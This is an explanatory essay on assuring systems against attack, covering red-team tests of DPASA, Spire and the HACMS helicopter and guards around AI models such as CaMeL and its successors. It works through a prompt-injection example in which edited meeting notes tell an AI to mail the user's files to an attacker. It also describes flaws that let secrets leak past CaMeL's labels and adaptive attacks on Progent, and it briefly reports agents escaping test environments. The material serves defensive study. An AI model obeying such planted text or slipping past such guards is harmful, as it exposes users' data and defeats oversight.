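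Sanders argues that existing ways of checking security could not show whether a design met targets like these. Guidelines for developers produce no numbers, formal methods usually cannot prove absolute security, and a red team's attacks are too small a sample. The DPASA team therefore combined logical arguments, experiments and a simulation.

The team set out its reasoning as an argument graph. The requirements are at the top, the services that the system must provide, such as handling an authorised publication correctly, are below them, and the assumptions on which each service depends are below those. Every assumption needs its own support. For example, the private keys stay secret only if nobody can guess or steal them. To show that nobody can guess them, the team relied on the choice of algorithm, the length of the keys and how long each key remains in use.

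The graph shows the team's assumptions, including that there was no insider threat and that the design was implemented faithfully. The team also assumed that attackers could not compromise a hard-wired device for cutting off communication, arguing that it was electrically isolated and physically protected.

### Modelling the effects of attacks

Nobody can list every attack on a system like this, so the team modelled what attacks do. In the simulation, an attacker takes a set average time to discover a vulnerability and another to exploit it. A successful attack either crashes a component, which stops the attack from spreading, or compromises it, which lets the attacker use it to reach others. The defenders may then detect the intrusion, unless the attacker also controls the sensors. They can respond by restarting a process, rebooting a machine or cutting it off permanently.

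Sanders varied the average time an attacker needs to find a vulnerability and measured how many publications and intrusions succeeded. Cutting that time from four hours to one raises the number of vulnerabilities found in a 12-hour mission from about three to about twelve. The searches of Firefox and OpenBSD suggest that AI models are shortening this time, so any design that depends on recovering faster than attackers make progress would have to speed up its recovery.

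The team also varied the number of operating systems and how many of them had process domains. Process domains are compartments inside a machine that keep an attacker who takes over one process from reaching the rest. The table gives the share of publications that succeeded in the simulation.

| Operating systems in use | All with process domains | None with process domains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 61% |
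| 3 | 82% | 63% |
| 2 | 78% | 52% |
| 1 | 76% | 59% |

Compartments made far more difference than diversity. One operating system with process domains did better than four without them. Without compartments, using two operating systems gave worse results than using one.

A rough calculation suggests why a little diversity can make a service less likely to survive. When Sanders left out attacks that travel in the application's own data, the success rates without process domains were 76, 57, 70 and 72 per cent for one, two, three and four operating systems. The core of the system was divided into four quadrants. Suppose the service needs three of them, and an attacker has a 24 per cent chance of defeating any given operating system. With one operating system throughout, the service survives 76 per cent of the time. With two, each running two quadrants, the attacker has more targets and the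 loss of either is fatal, so the service survives only 0.76 × 0.76, or 58 per cent of the time. Three operating systems give 72 per cent and four give 76. These results are close to the simulation's, though perhaps partly by luck, because the simulation counted successful publications and this calculation counts surviving systems.

None of these figures is close to 100 per cent, but they are not predictions of how the real system would perform. Sanders concludes that the model can reliably compare designs, but that the accuracy of its absolute numbers is unknown. An engineer can therefore use it to choose between designs, but a commander cannot rely on it to judge whether the system meets the requirement.

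In the project's second phase, the team took seven goals an attacker might have, such as preventing a publication or reading secret data, and broke each into steps. They found 216 minimal attacks, meaning combinations in which every step is necessary. From these they could see where to test, since a defence against a step that many attacks share blocks them all. Sanders could not say whether anyone could measure what share of possible attacks such testing covers.

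Pal and colleagues report that a survivable combat information system withstood several hours of attack by sophisticated red teams with full knowledge of the system and often inside access. This is stronger evidence than the simulation because real people were trying to make the system fail. But surviving for several hours is weaker evidence than a demonstrated rate of 95 per cent over 12 hours.

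### The power-grid experiment

In April 2017 Babay and colleagues had a red team from Sandia National Laboratories attack two control systems for a power grid. The team had the expertise of a nation state's hackers. Such control systems, known as SCADA, collect readings from field equipment, display them to an operator and send out commands. One of the tested systems was a commercial product, configured according to NIST's recommended practices. The other was Spire, an intrusion-tolerant system that Babay's team built.

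The attackers began with the commercial system, working from the company's ordinary office network. A firewall separated this network from the one that ran the equipment, and nobody expected them to do any damage from there. Within a few hours they had got through the firewall, copied the memory of a controller that operates circuit breakers, and taken control of it by uploading altered settings. When the organisers gave them direct access to the equipment's network, they also blocked correct readings from reaching the operator's screen and sent false ones.

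Starting from the same position, the red team still could not see any of Spire after a couple of hours and asked to move to Spire's operations network. They spent two days there trying to impersonate machines, intercept messages and flood the network with traffic, but none of these attacks worked.

On the third day the organisers gave the attackers partial control of one of Spire's four replicas. The attackers shut down its communications, but the other three kept working. They then tried known exploits to gain full control of the machine, which failed because its operating system was up to date. Even after the organisers gave them full control and the latest source code, they could not disrupt the service.

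Replication explains only part of the difference between the two systems' results. Babay and colleagues credit the results of the first two days mainly to careful network settings and encryption. They had fixed in advance which machine could use which address, blocked all unnecessary traffic, and connected the breaker controller to its protective proxy with a dedicated cable. They think that without these measures, the red team would probably have at least denied service without attacking Spire itself. A commercial system with the same precautions might have done much better.

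The third day was the real test of tolerance. Spire's design assumes that no more than one of its four replicas is compromised, and the rules met that assumption by giving the attackers exactly one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Spire works under that condition, but much weaker evidence about how hard it is to compromise a second replica. Babay and colleagues acknowledge that the red team might have caused damage with more time.

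In 2018, a six-replica version of Spire ran for six days in a disused power plant, where it controlled real breakers without disturbing the plant's other systems. It displayed changes faster than the plant's commercial system. Nobody attacked it there, so the test showed only that intrusion tolerance is practical at that scale and need not be slow.

### The HACMS helicopter

HACMS, the DARPA programme that used the seL4 kernel, protected a Boeing helicopter by a different method. A helicopter has to be light and cannot easily carry seven copies of everything, so the designers separated the parts that an attacker might take over from the parts that keep the aircraft safe.

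The Unmanned Little Bird can fly itself, though it carries a safety pilot during tests. Its original designers had thought much more about safety than about attack. In 2013 a red team compromised its software and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that this took less than an hour, because of faults in configuration and in how third-party components handled memory.

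The helicopter has a flight computer, which controls the flying, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how Boeing's engineers rebuilt the mission computer in stages. They first put all its software in one virtual machine, a simulated computer running on top of seL4. This added no security by itself, because an attacker who got in could still reach everything. They then split the software among several virtual machines that could communicate only through a few narrow channels. Finally, they rewrote the most critical parts, such as those for ground communication and mission management, in a language that rules out many memory errors.

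The developers left the camera software in a virtual machine running ordinary Linux and expected it to have vulnerabilities. An attacker who took it over could send false data to the program that managed the mission, but could not write to that program's memory or reach the flight computer directly. The mission program checked all data from the camera software before using it.

In February 2017 the rebuilt helicopter flew around hills near Mesa, Arizona, while under attack. Malicious camera software tried to change the helicopter's route and make it enter simulated forbidden airspace. A virus on a USB device tried to spread from the data-logging software to the rest of the mission computer and disable the camera. The red team had all the code and documentation, and the organisers had given them full control of the camera's virtual machine. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the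 helicopter kept flying safely and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

This result is more informative than a test in which attackers fail to get in, because these attackers started inside. The comparison with 2013 is also unusually good because it involves the same aircraft before and after the changes. Cofer and colleagues add that the red team found no exploitable vulnerability in the parts the engineers had rebuilt.

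The claim did not cover every attack, however. The team assumed that anybody with an authorised user's identity may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft. They also accepted that attackers can always jam the radio, so they could not guarantee that the owner's commands would arrive. They could still require the helicopter to reject unauthorised commands and to follow a set procedure when it loses contact.

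### What still has to be free of flaws

seL4 made it safe to give up the camera software. With a flaw in the kernel's isolation, an attacker in the camera's machine could have taken over the mission program. The flight computer ran a commercial operating system that nobody had formally verified. The engineers accepted this because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world. Both decisions rest on the claim that seL4 contains no exploitable flaw in its isolation, and the proof of the kernel is the evidence for it.

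Security engineers call the parts that must work correctly for a security property to hold the trusted computing base. "Trusted" here means only that the system depends on them, whether or not they deserve it. On the helicopter this base was larger than the kernel. It also included the configuration that says which component may talk to which, and the component that decides whether a command is genuine. Each of the three projects had such a base:

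| System | What attackers may take | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| DPASA | Individual machines in the core | The network cards that filter and encrypt traffic, the keys and the hard-wired cut-off device |
| Spire | One replica out of four | The agreement protocol, the network settings and the operating system that the replicas share |
| HACMS helicopter | The camera's virtual machine | seL4, its configuration and the components that check commands and camera data |

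Replication reduces this dependence but does not remove it. No single replica has to be sound, but replication still depends on the assumption that no flaw within the attacker's reach is common to too many replicas. This is easier to believe than that no replica has any flaw, but it is still a claim about the absence of flaws. Spire's random changes in memory layout protect its own programs but not the operating system, which was the same on every replica. Babay and colleagues say that an attacker could use a known flaw in the operating system to take control of the whole system. They kept the operating system up to date for this reason, so Spire's tolerance of attacks relied partly on preventing and removing flaws.

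Designers can choose how much the system relies on its trusted part. Some give every replica a small tamper-resistant component that prevents it from sending conflicting messages to different replicas. In the earlier example, this would have stopped C from sending A one order and B another. A system built this way can tolerate f compromised replicas with 2f + 1 in total, so tolerating one takes three replicas instead of the four that the ordinary protocol needs. The company needs one fewer server, but if attackers find a flaw in the component, the system loses the protection that the extra replica would have provided.

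The two claims are therefore less separate in practice than in their definitions. A system can keep working with thousands of flaws, as long as they are in parts that can be compromised without stopping the service. Some part must still withstand attack, but under the survivability approach it can be much smaller than the whole system. The original software for the helicopter's mission computer had 87,000 lines of code and ran on top of Linux. Nobody could realistically have proved all of that correct, but it was feasible to prove a kernel as small as seL4 correct.

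The benefit depends on the service. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the method works for properties that the arrangement of components can enforce, and that it helps less when safety depends on too many trusted components or on very large ones. A small program can check that a command carries a valid signature, or that a waypoint lies outside forbidden airspace. If the mission had been to photograph the right building, the camera software would have had to work correctly, because isolating it could not correct a false picture that passed every check.

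## The case for treating an AI model as untrusted and assuring what surrounds it

Engineers can treat an AI model as the HACMS team treated the helicopter's camera software, by assuming that an attacker may take it over. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025). They advise developers to trust learned components as little as possible and to rely on simpler components around them, which engineers can assure by ordinary methods.

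Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system as being in one of four states: OK, error, safe failure or unsafe failure. Suppose a train's computer miscalculates the train's speed. The train is now in the error state, although nobody on board has noticed. If a second computer corrects the figure, the train returns to OK. If the brakes stop the train instead, the failure is safe because it only delays the passengers. If the train takes a bend too fast and derails, the failure is unsafe.

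Fault avoidance (also called fault prevention) aims to keep a system in the OK state, and fault tolerance returns it to that state after an error. Failure management ensures that any failure is safe and then gets the system working again. Resilience means recovering from an unsafe failure, for example by redesigning the signals after a crash, so it is of little use where the harm would be irreversible.

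Aircraft makers rely mainly on fault avoidance for their software. They write down what each component must do, show that the design does it, and show that nothing else in the component can cause harm. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can currently do this for a learned component. It often has no specification, and its developers cannot explain why it works in a way that others could check. The developers hope that a model that does well on its training examples will also do well on similar ones, but they have no strong way to guarantee it. Statistical testing cannot provide this assurance where failures must be extremely rare, because it would take too many tests.

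Finding failures and training them away may also achieve less than it seems to. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars. In it, two systems each fail seriously about once in a million requests. One has 100 faults, and each causes a failure once in 100 million requests. The other has 100,000 faults, and each causes a failure once in 100 billion. After a billion requests, the developers of the first system have probably seen all its faults. The developers of the second have seen about 1 per cent of its faults, and fixing those will hardly change the failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby expect AI models to resemble the second system. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for the rare inputs that cause failures.

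They contrast their view with what they call the trustworthiness perspective, whose supporters try to assure the model itself through careful training, testing and built-in guardrails. They see merit in both and place systems on a spectrum between them, according to how much of the argument for a system's safety relies on the model behaving well. They object to built-in guardrails mainly because these share the model's representation of the world, so whatever causes errors in the model may also cause errors in the guardrail. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, more bluntly call aligning opaque models an intractable problem and urge engineers to pursue the safe use of AI instead of safe AI.

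### What a guard can promise

A guard is a separate, usually simpler component that checks or limits what another component does. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-flown unmanned aircraft that counts as safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system works out where the aircraft is, and if it is about to leave the block, an ordinary guidance system takes over and turns it back. If the aircraft flies at 40 metres a second and may need ten seconds to turn, the guard has to take over 400 metres before the boundary.

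This argument doesn't depend on how the AI chooses its route, so engineers can be very confident that the aircraft will stay in its airspace while assuming almost nothing about the AI. But they must assume that the navigation system reports the correct position. An attacker who can feed it false positions can get past the guard without touching the AI.

The benefit of a guard is easiest to calculate when failures are accidental. Suppose an AI gives a dangerous command once in every 10,000 commands, and engineers are 99 per cent sure that the guard has no flaws. Even if a flawed guard would miss every dangerous command, the chance that a given command is dangerous and gets through is roughly 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. If an attacker can make the AI give dangerous commands at will, the first factor no longer applies, and the case for the whole system depends on the case for the guard.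 There is still a 1 per cent chance that the guard has a flaw, though the attacker would have to find it.

### Guards that need AI to see

Some guards cannot be simple. A guard that keeps a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians has to locate them, and doing so reliably takes AI. If the guard uses the car's own model of the road, it will miss any pedestrian that the car has missed.

In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown", so it never correctly predicted where she was heading. A guard that checked the car's planned path against the same data would have had no better information.

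Engineers can avoid this problem with a cruder guard, such as a radar that triggers the emergency brakes, but such a guard prevents only some accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American tests in which automatic emergency braking did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. A crude guard may also brake hard for a harmless object, such as a cardboard box.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest copying nuclear power stations, which have three layers of control. One system operates the plant, a limitation system steps in to keep it within safe bounds, and a simple shutdown system provides the strong assurance. In a car, a second AI system with its own sensors could handle most of the dangers that the main one misses, so that the car seldom needs its emergency brakes. The second AI would not have to be very reliable, because the argument for safety would still depend on the brakes. They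 warn against multiplying the failure rates of the two AI systems to estimate how often both will fail, since some situations are hard for both.

Sometimes it is better to change the task. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not need to recognise pedestrians.

### How CaMeL protects an email assistant

An email assistant is easier to guard than a car in one respect. A command to send a particular file to a particular address has a clear meaning, so an ordinary program can check it without AI to interpret the scene.

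The main danger is prompt injection. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Simon Willison, the programmer who named this kind of attack, proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads emails. A quarantined model reads emails but has no tools.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes a weakness in this design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes one of its examples. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. Suppose an attacker has managed to edit the notes, adding a line that tells any AI to send all the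 user's files to the attacker's address. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts Bob's address and the name of the document, fetches the document and sends it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the notes and attaches labels that record where the text came from and who may read it.
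3. The interpreter gives the notes to the quarantined model and asks for Bob's address. The model reads the attacker's line, but it has no tools and cannot add a step to the program. The worst it can do here is to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.
4. The interpreter stores the address, which inherits the labels of the notes. The privileged model never sees it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy check, a piece of code that examines the proposed action and the labels on the data. This policy allows emails only to trusted recipients. The attacker's address is not on the list, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

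Willison's original design would have stopped the attacker from adding new actions, but it would still have sent Bob's document to the attacker. CaMeL's labels and policy check prevent that.

The same check can interfere with honest requests. Bob's real address also comes from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted unless the user has approved it in some other way, such as by listing it in an address book. Otherwise CaMeL has to ask the user for approval. Its developers acknowledge that people who are asked too often may start approving everything.

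### What the protection costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which assistants carry out tasks such as paying bills and answering messages while attackers try to hijack them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports published results in which CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected assistant. No attack of the kind CaMeL was built to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much text, which makes it more expensive to run.

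Later tests showed a larger drop in task completion. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. They also built their own agent, Randori, and quoted results for TypeGuard, a related system, on Slack messaging tasks. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Tasks | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
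|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2 | Banking | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5 | Banking | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Randori with GPT-5.2 | Banking | – | 36 of 48 |
| Randori with MiMo-v2.5 | Banking | – | 31 of 48 |
| CaMeL | Slack | – | 7 of 21 |
| TypeGuard | Slack | 15 of 21 | 8 of 21 |

With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only a little over half as many banking tasks as it did with the checks off.

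Much of the security came from separating the two models. AgentDojo's banking tests pair 16 tasks with nine attacks, making 144 combinations. In 97 of them, the attack needs an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so it should fail even without policy checks. In the other 47, the plan contains an action that the attacker could use. With the checks off, CaMeL resisted the attack in all 141 runs of these 47 combinations with GPT-5.2 and in 138 of 141 with MiMo-v2.5.

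The policy checks stopped very few of the benchmark's attacks and prevented the assistant from completing many tasks. But those attacks are fixed in advance, so these figures can understate the checks' value. An attacker who knew that the assistant had no policy checks would concentrate on changing addresses and amounts, which the checks are meant to prevent.

Randori avoids most of this drawback by allowing exceptions. While writing its program, the planner can specify that a particular piece of untrusted data, such as the amount on a bill, will be accepted. It does this before seeing any of the data, so an attacker's text cannot cause an exception. Randori also tests the program in a simulated environment before running it in the real one. Attackers succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs under attack.

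In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Microsoft researchers Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) question how people measure the effect of guards on an agent's usefulness. They note that guards like CaMeL can reduce task completion by up to 30 per cent on AgentDojo. But these comparisons count a task as failed if the guard would have needed to ask a person, while many real agents without such guards ask for approval before almost any action that matters. The researchers therefore counted approvals. They gave their agent, Prudentia, the policies so that it could plan around them, which cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, Prudentia can also ask the user to approve the email once instead of approving each job.

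*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), another successor to CaMeL, checks the whole plan before any of it runs. Suppose a company's security assistant may disconnect a computer only after a manager approves. CaMeL checks this rule when the assistant is about to disconnect the computer, which may be at the end of a long investigation. CaMeLoT instead converts the plan into a diagram of possible steps and checks every path through it. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT shows it to the planner, which can add the missing request for approval. Because the diagram simplifies loops, CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

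The method works less well for agents that use a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write the entire program before it saw the screen. The program had to cover every pop-up and error message that might appear, so programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. Using a leading commercial model, the protected agent kept 57 per cent of the unprotected agent's performance with five attempts at each task, and 28 per cent with one.

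### Simpler rules

Somebody has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date, and many organisations will not do this well. A simpler approach is to limit which abilities an agent has at the same time. Willison warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instructions, look up a secret and send it to the stranger, but removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

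Under Meta's 2025 Agents Rule of Two, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities in one session: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. If it needs all three, a person should supervise it. The rule is similar to Willison's list but broader, because it also covers damage such as deleted files.

An ordinary email assistant has all three abilities, so its developers would have to split it up. One session might read and sort messages from strangers but be unable to send anything, and another might send emails using only what the user has typed. If strangers can edit the meeting notes, neither session could carry out the request about Bob's document without supervision.

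Both rules are easy to check, because a reviewer needs only a list of what the agent can reach. But two abilities can be enough to cause harm. An agent that reads strangers' comments and posts replies from a company's public account could publish an insult even if it has no access to private data.

All these designs make agents safer by making them less general. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) quotes 11 researchers who say their own designs "constrain the actions of agents to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

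### Harm within permitted actions

A guard that checks actions cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted ones. In both successful attacks on Randori, a user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. The planner had already allowed payment details to come from the file, because the task could not be done otherwise. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's own tests included a successful attack of the same kind, and they see such attacks as a limit of guards that track where data comes from. To stop one, an agent would have to judge from the meaning of the request that it looked suspicious.

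The same could happen with Bob's document. The attacker could leave Bob's address alone and change the name of the document in the notes. If the policy lets Bob read both documents, CaMeL will send him the wrong one.

Agents that work from the screen are more exposed. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so it clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's website. The agent followed its plan exactly, but the model that read the screen gave it wrong information. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, but they found attacks that got past both.

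Guards on actions also don't stop text from misleading people. If an attacker plants a false figure in a report and the assistant repeats it in a summary, the assistant has taken no forbidden action. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this problem from its aims.

### Flaws in the guard

Garby and colleagues found several flaws in CaMeL. One leaks a secret through a line of code that the program skips. For example, a program might have two yes-or-no values, A and B, which both start as "yes" and which anyone may read. If the customer's bank balance is above a certain amount, the program changes A to "no". If A is still "yes", it changes B to "no". If B is still "yes", it sends an email.

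For a rich customer, A becomes "no", so the program skips the line that would have changed B. CaMeL labels a value as secret only when the program changes it, so B keeps its public label and the email goes out. No email goes out for a poorer customer, so anyone watching for it learns whether the balance is high. An attacker who can only edit the meeting notes can't make the planner write this program, but the labels are supposed to protect secrets whatever the planner writes.

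Another flaw is that CaMeL retries a failed attempt from outside the part of the software that tracks labels. Whether a policy check blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret piece by piece. A third flaw, more directly relevant to the email assistant, is that when a program inserted untrusted text into a longer piece of text, CaMeL treated the result as trusted.

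Garby and colleagues responded much as the seL4 developers did. They proved, with a program checking the proof, that the interpreter behind Randori does not let information flow where its label forbids. This rules out leaks like the one through B. The proof still assumes that developers label data correctly and put checks on every sensitive action. Narisetty and colleagues think deployed systems are most likely to fail to meet this assumption. They point out that CaMeL and similar systems trust whatever the user types, although an attacker may trick a user into pasting in hostile text.

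Containment can fail too, and in 2026 AI developers disclosed that agents had got out of test environments.

There is little evidence yet about how well these guards withstand adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds such guards, tested one called Progent. Progent lets an agent use only certain tools in certain ways, but a language model writes the rules and can relax them during a task. In their adaptive attack, the researchers therefore tried to persuade that model that a malicious action was a routine step the user had already authorised. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 4.2 per cent with it. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time.

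This is mildly encouraging, but the test used a small, weak agent and only one adaptive attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise also made the attack less persuasive to the agent itself. Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under ordinary attack from 45 to 27 per cent. The better reason to expect guards like CaMeL to withstand attack is that they enforce fixed rules, which apply however the attack is worded. An attacker therefore has to find a flaw in the guard or do harm with actions it permits.

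### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious version of this approach would check the consequences of an AI system's actions as well as the actions themselves. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof or similar guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

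Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam. The world model would describe how rain and gate positions affect the water level, and how uncertain those relationships are. The specification might require that the chance of the dam overflowing in any year stay below one in a million. The verifier would show that the AI's decisions meet this limit for all the weather the world model allows.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide this level of confidence, especially against attackers, who may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theoretical understanding of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent a decade.

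Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals "speculative". The hardest requirement is a world model that covers every future effect that matters to safety. This may be feasible for a dam, because engineers understand how water behaves. For an email assistant, the model would have to predict what people will do after reading the assistant's messages. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that terms such as "harm" are hard to define mathematically, and suggest using several specifications at once or learning them from data. A specification learned from data would bring back some of the uncertainty the proof was supposed to remove.

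Like the seL4 proof, the guarantee covers only what its model includes. If the model of the dam assumes that the water gauges are accurate, someone who tampers with a gauge can cause a flood without contradicting the proof.

Dalrymple worked at the time for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funding body, whose Safeguarded AI programme set out to develop tools of this kind. Some of the 2026 successors to CaMeL already do something similar on a much smaller scale. CaMeLoT has a model of what a plan can do, a precise statement of the rules and a program that checks one against the other. Its model covers which tools the assistant may use and in what order, but not what happens after Bob opens the email.

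## The case for making the AI model itself resist attack

A guard can check who will receive an email far more easily than whether the email is harmful. Suppose a user asks a general assistant how a certain pesticide affects the nerves. The answer might help a nurse treat a farm worker or help somebody plan a poisoning. It contains no address or payment that an ordinary program could check against a list. To judge the answer, a guard has to understand it about as well as the assistant does, so the guard has to be an AI model too.

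CaMeL would not prevent jailbreaks, because it treats whatever the user types as trusted, and in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker. Developers also cannot list every acceptable answer for an assistant that people ask about everything from tax law to toxicology. Any justified confidence in such an assistant must therefore come partly from the model and the safeguards trained around it. Bloomfield and Rushby call this view the trustworthiness perspective.

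A model that resists attack is useful even behind a good guard, because it may detect something odd about an attack that uses only permitted actions, such as the false payment requests that fooled Randori.

### Training against the worst case

In adversarial training, a developer attacks a model while training it. The developer looks for the model settings θ that achieve:

min over θ of the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

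Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and δ is an attacker's change to the picture, chosen from the set of allowed changes Δ. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner part finds the most damaging allowed change to each picture, and the outer part finds the model's settings for which even that change does little harm.

A training program approximates this by alternating between altering pictures and adjusting the model. For each colour value in a picture of a cat, it works out whether raising or lowering the value would increase the loss. It moves every value slightly in that direction, pulls back any that have passed the limit, and repeats these steps. Then it adjusts the model to do better on the altered picture.

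Tiny changes to a picture can do damage because they add up. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 3,072 colour values, and an attacker is usually allowed to change each value by up to eight steps out of 255. Suppose changing any one value by one step moves the model's score for "cat" by 0.001. Changing one value by eight steps then moves the score by 0.008, but changing all of them by eight steps in the harmful direction moves it by about 25.

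RobustBench ranks models by how well they withstand such changes. In April 2026 the leading model on CIFAR-10 labelled 93.68 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and 73.71 per cent under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The attacks overturned about a fifth of its correct answers. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed this model, which dates from 2024, first in June 2026, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models in this category.

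More computing power alone will probably not close the gap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the leading model, estimates that matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. People score only about 90 per cent, because roughly a tenth of the altered pictures no longer match their labels.

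A score like 73.71 per cent is also an upper limit, because a better attack can lower it. The second-placed model scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10 per cent.

### A certificate from a vote

A robustness certificate avoids this problem by proving that no change within a defined set alters a model's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to obtain one for any image classifier. The method adds random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, to every colour value in a picture, then runs the classifier on the noisy picture. It repeats this many times with fresh noise and returns the most common label.

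Suppose the classifier calls a noisy copy of the picture x "cat" with probability p, which is more than half. An attacker then changes the picture by δ, whose size, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. We can find how large a change still leaves "cat" with a majority by treating the noisy copies as a cloud centred on x. The attacker's change moves the whole cloud a distance ‖δ‖ without altering its shape.

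We know only that the classifier's "cat" region contains a share p of the old cloud. In the worst case, the region contains as little of the new cloud as possible, so it consists of the points that are most likely in the old cloud relative to the new one. These are the points furthest in the direction opposite to the attacker's change. The region therefore has a flat edge at right angles to that change, and only distance along the direction of the change matters.

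Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of that function. For the region to contain a share p of the old cloud, its edge must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the attack, the edge is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ from the cloud's new centre, so "cat" gets a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the votes. That share is more than half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than the certified radius:

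R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. The earlier picture, with 150,528 colour values, has far too many one-step variations for anyone to check individually. A radius of 1.16 covers every such variation in which at most about 88,000 values change. If p were 0.999, the radius would be about 1.55, which covers all the one-step variations.

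Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large classifier, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. The estimate took 110 seconds per picture and left at most a 0.1 per cent chance that a stated radius was too large. They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Radius | Correct and certified at that radius | Correct without attack |
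|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. The certificate guarantees only that the answer will not change within that radius, so a wrong answer can also be certified. The program gives no answer when the vote is too close, and an attacker may be able to cause this by altering a picture until the vote is nearly even. The user then gets no service, even though the certificate still holds.

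The main limitation is that a certificate covers only small changes, as measured by a particular distance, and two photographs of the same cat from different angles are very far apart by that measure. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that can be used to certify differently shaped sets of changes, as well as several negative results about the method.

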